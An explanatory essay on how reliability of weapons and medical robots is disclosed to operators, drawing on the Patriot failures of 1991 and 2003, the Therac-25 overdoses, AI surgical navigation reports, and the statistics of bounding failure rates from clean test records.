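# Reporting the Reliability of Combat and Medical Robots to the People Who Operate Them

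## What does it mean for a robot to report its reliability?

Reliability disclosure means telling the people who operate a machine how often, when and how it fails. It matters most where failure can kill, as with weapons that pick out targets and robots that cut or irradiate patients. A human operator usually supervises such a machine and is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong. The operator can accept, check or override what the machine does, but can hardly choose well among these without some idea of where the machine tends to fail.

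*Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016) calls a mechanism for reporting a robot's reliability "fundamental" where an unreliable robot could injure or kill someone, as in combat or medicine. Its military example is a robot that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and acts on the mistake. People can argue afterwards about who was responsible, but the damage is irreversible, and an overseer who learns the robot's failure rate only after the strike can't use it to protect the people in the building.

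This argument relies on imagined cases, and the three computer scientists reported no experiment of their own to support it. A year later, in the journal version, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) dropped the sentence containing "fundamental" and asked more specifically that overseers have constant access to measurements of the machine's reliability in its current situation. They also conceded that their beliefs about the benefits of transparency still needed testing.

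### One meaning of transparency among several

Roboticists use "transparency" to mean several different things, and a designer can easily provide one while neglecting the rest. The Principles of Robotics, which Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published in 2011, require that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that vulnerable users do not mistake it for something else. A care robot could fully meet that requirement and still give one in ten patients the wrong dose.

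In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, proposed that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, so that the user of a care robot could ask why it had just done something and get an answer they understood. Such an explanation covers a single action, whereas reliability concerns how a robot performs over many. A surgeon may understand exactly why a robot stopped without knowing how often it stops, and engineers on a test range can measure the failure rate of a machine whose workings nobody can explain.

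Some researchers have instead built robots that alert the user when they detect something abnormal in their own behaviour. But Theodorou and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a robot is not guaranteed to detect its own misbehaviour.

Reliability disclosure rests on a narrower idea, the system's tendency to make errors in a given context. Theodorou and colleagues trace this idea to *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), in which students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of a fallible automated aid. The link is somewhat indirect, since the 2003 paper's abstract discusses trust and reliance without using the word transparency. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), written from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, presented the study as containing a definition of transparency, and Theodorou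 and colleagues follow its wording closely.

Lyons and the later authors also say that the extra information helps people calibrate their trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues reported that students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more "even when the trust was unwarranted". So telling people about errors does not guarantee that they will trust the machine the right amount.

### Trust that fits the machine

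Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions over a stated period or number of uses. The conditions matter a great deal. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose sensors detect signs of life less well in mountains. A single figure averaged over all terrain would overstate the robot's reliability for a team in the mountains and understate it for a team on the plain.

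Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust, by contrast, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator who fully trusts a system may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on.

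Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and Parasuraman and Riley described both in 1997. Misuse is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and disuse is relying on it less. (Misuse in this sense has nothing to do with malice, or with turning a machine to a purpose its makers never intended.)

The overseer in the civilian building case misuses the machine if it often mislabels buildings and he accepts its label unchecked. For a medical example of misuse, Theodorou and colleagues imagine a care robot for elderly people that breaks down without its patients noticing, so they keep depending on it and put their health at risk. The same robot can fall into disuse while working properly, if patients are too frightened or distrustful to let it near them and miss their treatment. A military example of disuse might be an air-defence crew ignoring a true missile warning because they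 have heard so many false alarms.

All four of these cases are hypothetical, but Lee and See collected real ones from outside war and medicine. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

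A crew told only that their system can fail may go from relying on it too much to relying on it too little. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in a machine's capability. An operator needs enough resolution to rely on the machine where it is dependable and check it elsewhere, so disclosure has to cover when and how a system fails as well as how often.

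### Four outcomes of a detection

Much of these machines' work is detection, such as deciding whether an aircraft is hostile or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Each decision has one of four outcomes. In a hit, the target is present and the machine signals it. In a miss, the target is present but the machine gives no signal. In a false alarm, the machine signals a target that isn't there, and in a correct rejection, there is no target and no signal. For an air-defence crew, a miss can let a missile through, and a false alarm can lead the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

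A single error rate does not show this difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that two systems each examine 100 radar tracks, ten of them hostile. The first misses five hostile tracks and raises no false alarms. The second catches all ten but also flags five harmless tracks. Both are right 95 times in 100, but the first system's crew must keep watching even when it reports nothing hostile, while the second system's crew must check its alarms before firing. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez complained that research on reliance had mostly considered the error rate alone and had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

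Designers can usually make a machine signal more readily, which reduces misses but increases false alarms, or less readily, which does the opposite. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that this often happens because nobody considered the base rate (how common the target is) when setting the trade-off. Where targets are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than hits, so a given alert may be much less likely to be true than the machine's overall accuracy suggests.

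The scheme does not fit everything a robot does. When a bone-milling robot's cutter strays two millimetres, the error is not one of detection, so its makers have to state its reliability in other terms, such as how often the cut departs from the plan by more than some tolerance.

### When operators hear, and who else needs to

Lyons writes that people need information before, during or after their work with a robot. Before use, they get it from manuals and training. Theodorou and colleagues are wary of manuals. They point out that the British principles are worded so loosely that technical documentation on a website would count as transparency, which leaves users to find, read and understand it. Lyons is more hopeful about training, where operators can learn what a system is for and how it reaches its results.

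During use, a display can show how far present conditions have changed the robot's reliability, which a manual cannot. Lyons imagines a military robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire and signals that its sensors work less well at the new altitude. In his search-and-rescue case, an operator who knows that the mountains have degraded the sensors can send another machine, send people, or let the robot carry on and treat its findings with more caution. This works only if the system can recognise the conditions that degrade its performance.

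Theodorou and colleagues warn that a system that exposes everything to everyone at all times may become unusable. They cite a study in which users without technical training could grasp basic ideas about machine learning but neither understood nor remembered raw sensor data. They would have a military robot show and record more than a robot receptionist, because its operator is a professional and the stakes are high.

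The remaining occasion for reporting reliability comes after someone finds a fault, when the manufacturer or an armed force sends out a notice. The notice is too late for anyone the fault has already harmed, but it serves as a warning before use for every other operator of the same model who receives and reads it.

People other than operators also have a claim to the information. Winfield listed five groups with different needs, and *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets out levels of transparency for each: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Certifiers want verified test results and technical detail, and investigators want a log of what happened before and during the accident, like a flight recorder's, but operators can't use any of this in the middle of a task.

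The list has no separate entry for the commander who decides whether to deploy a weapon, or for the hospital that decides whether to buy a robot. This gap matters because they largely determine which machine the operator gets and how much training comes with it. Patients are also an unusual case. The patient of a care robot is its user, but a patient under anaesthetic cannot override anything and can use figures about the robot only before the operation. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, as concerning the causes of a system's actions and decisions. That is closer to Winfield's explanations than to a failure rate.

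### How much the machines do unaided

The machines at issue are air-defence systems, armed drones, surgical robots and automated radiation machines, and the medical ones are much better documented. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the 49 surgical robots they could identify among devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two of them (86%) work only under the surgeon's continuous control. Four can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and the other three, the most autonomous in the review, can also generate a plan for the individual patient. These are counts of models, so they do not show what share of operations involves any autonomy.

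"Reliability" means different things for the robots at the two ends of this range. The surgeon controls the da Vinci system's instruments throughout, and the robot performs no task automatically, so it fails when the instruments do not follow the surgeon's hand movements. The TSolution One draws up a plan from the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches, so it can also fail by accurately following a bad plan.

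Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, also describe most robotic surgery as manipulation at a distance. They add that machines already run programmed sequences on living tissue, under supervision, in bone milling, laser eye surgery and stereotactic radiosurgery, where a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the skull. They place robotic bone milling at level 4 of a scale that ends at 5, while Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 of theirs. The two accounts differ mostly in their labels, since in both the surgeon supervises while the machine cuts. Gumbs and colleagues also consider pacemakers fully autonomous, even though they are not called that, and no clinician would be there to read a pacemaker's display during use.

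*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September that a robot had completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, while surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals.

Military air-defence systems find, track and help classify aircraft and missiles, and some have automatic modes in which they can fire unless the crew intervene. Lyons described the military drones of 2013 as teleoperated, meaning that a person flew them from a distance. He expected that operators would later supervise several robots at once, and that some robots might be given the authority to make lethal decisions. His description is thirteen years old, so it can't be relied on for the drones in service now.

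### What experiments on decision aids can tell us about robots

Much of the experimental evidence on disclosure comes from decision aids, which offer an answer and leave the action to a person. The aid that Dzindolet and colleagues gave their students was of this kind. These experiments are still relevant to robots because the operator faces much the same problem. The machine's output is usually right, but the operator can't be certain of it and has to either accept it or spend effort checking it. An air-defence officer looking at a track marked hostile is in roughly that position.

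The comparison with decision aids weakens as the robot does more. A decision aid waits for an answer, but a robot that is already cutting or firing may leave its supervisor only a few seconds and a stop button. Without time to act, a well-calibrated operator is no safer than a badly calibrated one. Supervising a robot is also seldom a yes-or-no choice. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is a graded process, which researchers simplify for convenience.

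Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the system, which trained crews and surgeons should have, could change how people perceive it and rely on it. Trust may also vary between domains. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, had theoretical reasons to expect this, but the earlier studies they discussed had not compared domains within a single experiment. A result from students searching for soldiers in slides might therefore apply to a radar crew but not to a surgical team.

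## What happened when operators were not told how a machine could fail?

Accidents involve trained operators and real machines, which many experiments on disclosure lack. But nobody can rerun an accident with a better-informed crew, so any claim that a warning would have prevented one is a judgement. That judgement depends on whether somebody already knew of the fault, whether the operators heard about it, and whether they had the time and means to act. Two cases from wars and two from hospitals differ considerably on these points.

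### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The US Army relied on Patriot, its mobile air-defence system, to stop such missiles. The Patriot battery responsible for Dhahran's air base was running that day but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

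When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next and searched only that area, known as the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection, so an error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

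The computer counted time since its last restart in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict a position it had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion dropped a small remainder. The loss works out at roughly a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million ticks and the error about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels several hundred metres. GAO calculated how the error grew:

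| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. (The 687 metres imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres, which is still several times too much.)

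The Army learned of the drift from Israel, whose commanders used data recorders on their own Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders available but decided not to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Since the shift is proportional to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software, but assumed that other users switched their systems off sooner than the Israelis did.

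The corrected software came out on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, leaving the target off centre, and that a software change was on its way. The office did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

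The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started its run by about the day of that message. It passed the 20-hour mark about three days before the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the deaths. Army officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

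Better disclosure would very probably have let this battery track the Scud. The Army had the data and two weeks to give crews a specific number of hours, and the remedy needed no new equipment. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the crew less than five minutes a day. However, GAO does not record whether the message of 21 February reached this crew, and if it did not, clearer wording would not have helped. The battery might also have tracked the Scud without destroying it, and the number of Scuds that Patriot hit in 1991 is disputed.

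*Machine Failing*, an article on military software in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes the failure to how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed Patriot. Engineers had designed the system to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site, and the article argues that developers in closer touch with users could have foreseen longer runs. This explanation is compatible with the one about disclosure. The Project Office sent a vague warning partly because it was wrong about how long crews ran their batteries, so developers and operators both lacked information they needed from each other.

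### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot made the opposite kind of error and raised false alarms on friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming directly at them. They sent an automatic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, which complied with their rules of engagement.

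The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile.

John Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that Army testers had seen misclassified tracks before, in a series of operational tests. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of how its Patriot operators had come to make these mistakes, and reviewed some 20 years of test reports. Developers did not fully deal with the problem in later software, and neither operator training nor written procedures covered it. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the weakness, but nobody tested whether they could.

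Hawley does not say for certain whether the crews were told about the problems. He writes that users were not informed or, if they were, that little effective action followed. More disclosure would fix only the first of these failures.

The Army did tell its crews something about the system's reliability, but what it told them was wrong. The Ministry of Defence found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised against generic threats rather than learning to spot false alarms. Hawley adds that they were taught to trust the system "without question", and says that users went on believing it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

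Hawley first blames the designers, who automated functions without considering the effect on operators and expected them to handle whatever the machine could not. Crews then relied too heavily on the machine, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced this overconfidence to the Gulf War, after which a self-satisfied Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode.

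Hawley had argued against this at the time. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automating air-defence command, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley therefore has some personal stake in this account, but the Army's own board of inquiry agreed with him about the training and criticised its "rote drills".

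Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also treat the problem as organisational. They compare how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis, the combat system on its warships. They conclude that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that their choices about training and doctrine can cause over-reliance.

The Ministry of Defence's account gives some reason to think that a crew that knew about the misclassification would have spared the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is a serious risk for a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar. Hawley also puts the time available at less than ten seconds, which would have been too short for the knowledge to help much. The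 ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from a summary of the inquiry into this accident, while Hawley mentions his in passing. Even so, *Machine Failing* expresses doubt that even experienced operators would have had enough time or information to overrule the system.

A general warning that Patriot made mistakes would also not have let the crew tell whether this was one of them. They needed a wider view of the airspace for that, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have.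 The RAF's board of inquiry counted each of these as a contributory factor, along with the routes assigned to returning aircraft, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Disclosure might have done more good in the Tornado's cockpit. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure that set off no warning. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the aircrew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. A warning would not have guaranteed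 a safe return, since the board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

The loss of the F/A-18 is harder to blame on ignorance of misclassification, because by then everyone had the loss of the Tornado as a warning. According to Hawley, commanders responded to the Tornado loss by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. They apparently wanted a second look at each target.

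Then interference between radars produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. The missile found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the director either did not know what his order would set off or forgot under the pressure of the moment. The director needed to know what the machine was about to do, and he could not have learned that from a figure for how often Patriot misclassifies aircraft. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents.

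Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots, of which these two shootdowns make up 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements, but in the third, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to him. No crew could have known either figure before the war.

*Machine Failing* argues that the underlying cause was how the Pentagon buys software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had identified friendly aircraft poorly in both training exercises and Iraq, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. According to the article, the Army and Raytheon developed the software in a fixed sequence that left users' feedback until nearly the end, when the basic design was too costly to change. If so, a candid warning would have left the crews to cope with a flaw that was still in the software.

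The Army's later tests give this argument some support. By the time the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, the shootdowns were notorious and the developers had set out to correct many of the faults. Hawley observed that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, though he also thought the unit was badly trained. In 2017 he wrote that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees how to question its classifications, yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned. These tests had no comparison group of unwarned crews, so they can't show how much the new candour helped.

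### The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

The Army had at least recorded Patriot's misclassifications in its tests. The maker of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, told hospitals that the accident they feared could not happen. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

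The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a low-current electron beam, or with X-rays that it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it struck the patient directly. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the maker, had fitted earlier models with hardware interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 it left much of this protection to software. The software had a timing fault. If an operator entered the wrong type of beam and corrected it within about eight seconds, the correction might not reach part of the machine.

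When something went wrong, the screen usually showed the word "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. In March 1986, after an operator in Tyler, Texas, made a quick correction, the machine stopped with Malfunction 54 and a reading that suggested the dose was too small. Such stops were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine irradiated the patient a second time. An AECL technician later testified that the code meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson and Turner also cite a therapist at another clinic who had seen about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

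After the first known overdose, at Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the electron beam could have come on without the equipment that spreads it out. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second overdose, at Hamilton, Ontario, AECL told users to check the turntable's position by eye, but users said AECL never told them that a patient had been hurt. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury a few months later, and AECL replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused it. After the accident in Tyler, the staff there asked AECL about other accidents, and AECL said it knew of no overdoses. They put the machine back into service, and within days it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

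AECL could have told the operators about the other patients, even though it had not yet found the timing fault and so could not explain exactly how the machine failed. A hospital that knew of suspected overdoses in Georgia, Ontario and Washington would have had good reason to keep the machine off after an unexplained error code and an injured patient, so fuller disclosure would probably have saved the second patient in Tyler. The first patient there had already received one overdose before the code appeared, so a clearer message could only have prevented his second.

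The physicist and the operator in Tyler worked out for themselves how to reproduce Malfunction 54. AECL then wrote to tell users to disable the key that operators used for editing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or the danger. The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software fault, which disabling the key did not prevent.

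This suggests that design is the deeper explanation. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single programming error, and point to AECL's excessive confidence in its software and the lack of independent hardware safeguards. The older Therac-20 had the same timing fault, and its operators did not know about the fault, but the machine's hardware interlocks had prevented it from hurting anyone.

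### Navigation in sinus surgery, 2021 to 2025

Nobody has established that the TruDi Navigation System was at fault. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The surgeon moves the instruments, so TruDi isn't a robot, but a surgeon who trusts a wrong position can cut in the wrong place. In 2021 its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device.

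*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, compares the reports that the FDA received before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years on the market without AI, TruDi drew unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

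An adverse-event report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury.

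The rise from eight reports to 100 is also not adjusted for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, or became more willing to report problems, the count would have risen even if the machine was no worse. Acclarent has described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points. If that is all it does, the most common alleged error, a wrong instrument position, may come from an older part of the system.

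It is also unclear what the maker knew and what it told surgeons. A lawsuit by one of the stroke patients alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new functions, and that the surgeon who operated on both patients had warned the company of unresolved issues. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. A surgeon working close to the carotid artery would want to know about an 80% target, and what it measured, before deciding how far to trust the display. But if the surgeon in these two cases did warn Acclarent, that surgeon already knew of problems, and it is unclear what further disclosure would have changed.

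The same investigation reports that Medtronic does acknowledge, on its website and in its product literature, that the AI in its implantable heart monitors can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The FDA still received at least 16 reports that these monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and some to "user confusion". A general warning that the AI can err would not have helped a clinician tell whether the AI had missed an event or the data had been displayed badly.

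## How is a failure rate established when failures are rare?

The Patriot Project Office could have told crews how many hours of continuous running were too many, because Israeli recorders had measured how fast the range gate shifted. That fault grew at a steady pace, so a few measurements were enough to predict it. Most failures come irregularly, and the direct way to learn how often they happen is to run the machine many times and count them. Before that, the testers have to decide what counts as a failure and in what conditions the machine has to work.

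### What to count

The definition of failure can greatly change the failure rate. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) reports a laboratory test of a robot that moves a surgical camera on spoken command. An attempt failed if it did not meet the definition of the task or took too long. The robot tried six tasks ten times each. It succeeded every time at three of them, eight times at two others, and five times at levelling the horizon. The average success rate was 85%, which is of little use to a surgeon who needs the robot to level the horizon because it succeeded at that task only half the time.

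In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) define reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a response to each request before a deadline. They point out that such software can fail even after programmers have removed every bug.

Testers also have to decide which part of the machine they are judging. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a robot try to remove the appendix from four live rabbits under a surgeon's supervision. It succeeded in three. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped an arm before the learned control program had done anything, and the team completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the learned program. That is fair when judging the program, but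 for the surgeon the robot failed in one of four operations.

A procedure with several stages has a failure rate for each stage and another for the whole procedure. In one set of tasks in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), the best method completed the first stage in every attempt, the second in 90% of attempts and the third in 60%. The third stage therefore succeeded in 67% of the attempts that had passed the second, but the robot's chance of finishing all three was 60%.

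Engineers express failure rates per use, per hour or per demand. A rate per use suits a surgical robot, and a rate per hour suits a radar that runs continuously. A rate per demand suits equipment that is mostly idle, such as an emergency stop, and measures how often the equipment fails when someone needs it. Converting between these rates is easy if failures come at a constant rate. A robot that fails once in 1,000 hours will fail in about one two-hour operation in 500.

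Total test hours can be misleading when the failure rate isn't constant, as with the Patriot's clock error. A thousand one-hour test runs would have added up to 1,000 hours without the error causing a lost target, yet a battery that had been on for 100 hours could not track a Scud at all.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose that a robot fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

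(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this comes to roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is too pessimistic for very short tests.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

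To support a claim that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 trials is too short, because a robot that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of completing it without a failure. If the robot fails once during the test, testers need roughly 4,700 trials in total.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and the test may have been too short to show it, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the robot fails. The bound also depends on the trials being independent. Ten attempts on one organ provide less evidence than one attempt on each of ten organs, because anything that makes the one organ easy affects all ten attempts.

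When a test or a war produces failures, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one. Hawley counted two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, a rate of 18%, but a sample that small is compatible with any rate from about 2% to 52%. Even that range is too precise, because commanders changed how they used Patriot after the first shootdown and the engagements were hardly independent.

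### Eight pig gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a 100% success rate for a surgical robot that operated without human intervention on eight pig gallbladders. The gallbladders were outside the body and had not been used in the robot's training. Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, because a robot that failed that often would still succeed in all eight trials one time in 20.

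The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), limits the robot's work to the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal, so ZME Science's headline, *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*, overstates what it did. According to the news account *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, this part has 17 steps, and the robot completed all of them on all eight organs. It paused for people to load new clips and swap tools, which a surgical nurse normally does.

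Success here meant finishing the steps, and the robot made mistakes along the way. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. The project page shows it overshooting its target with a clip and, in another case, trying to clip two tubes instead of one. Counting a corrected mistake as a success is reasonable, because what matters to the patient is the outcome. But a surgeon supervising the robot would also want to know the number of corrections, since in a living patient some of those mistakes might do harm before the robot could correct them.

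Counting steps instead of organs does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate of the whole procedure. Seventeen steps on eight organs make 136 successes, which lowers the upper bound to 2.2% per step, but a robot that failed at 2.2% of steps would fail somewhere in a 17-step procedure 31% of the time. *SRT-H* notes that the probability of failure increases with the length of the procedure. For the whole procedure to fail less than once in 1,000 times, each of the 17 steps would have to fail less than about once in 17,000.

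A version of the same robot without its wrist cameras did worse. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded in seven of nine attempts, three at each of three steps. This is a weak measurement, compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 3% to 60%, but it suggests that a robot with a dirty or blocked wrist camera might not match the 100% success rate. The paper also gives written success criteria for simulator replays of these steps. For example, the first clip had to close around the correct tube and stay there when the applier opened.

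Kim and colleagues set out to show that a robot could do these steps unaided on real tissue. Eight organs are enough to show this, but a surgeon would need results from far more to know how often the robot would fail.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must be so reliable that no practical amount of testing could show that they are. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes requirements that certain safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine running day and night, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

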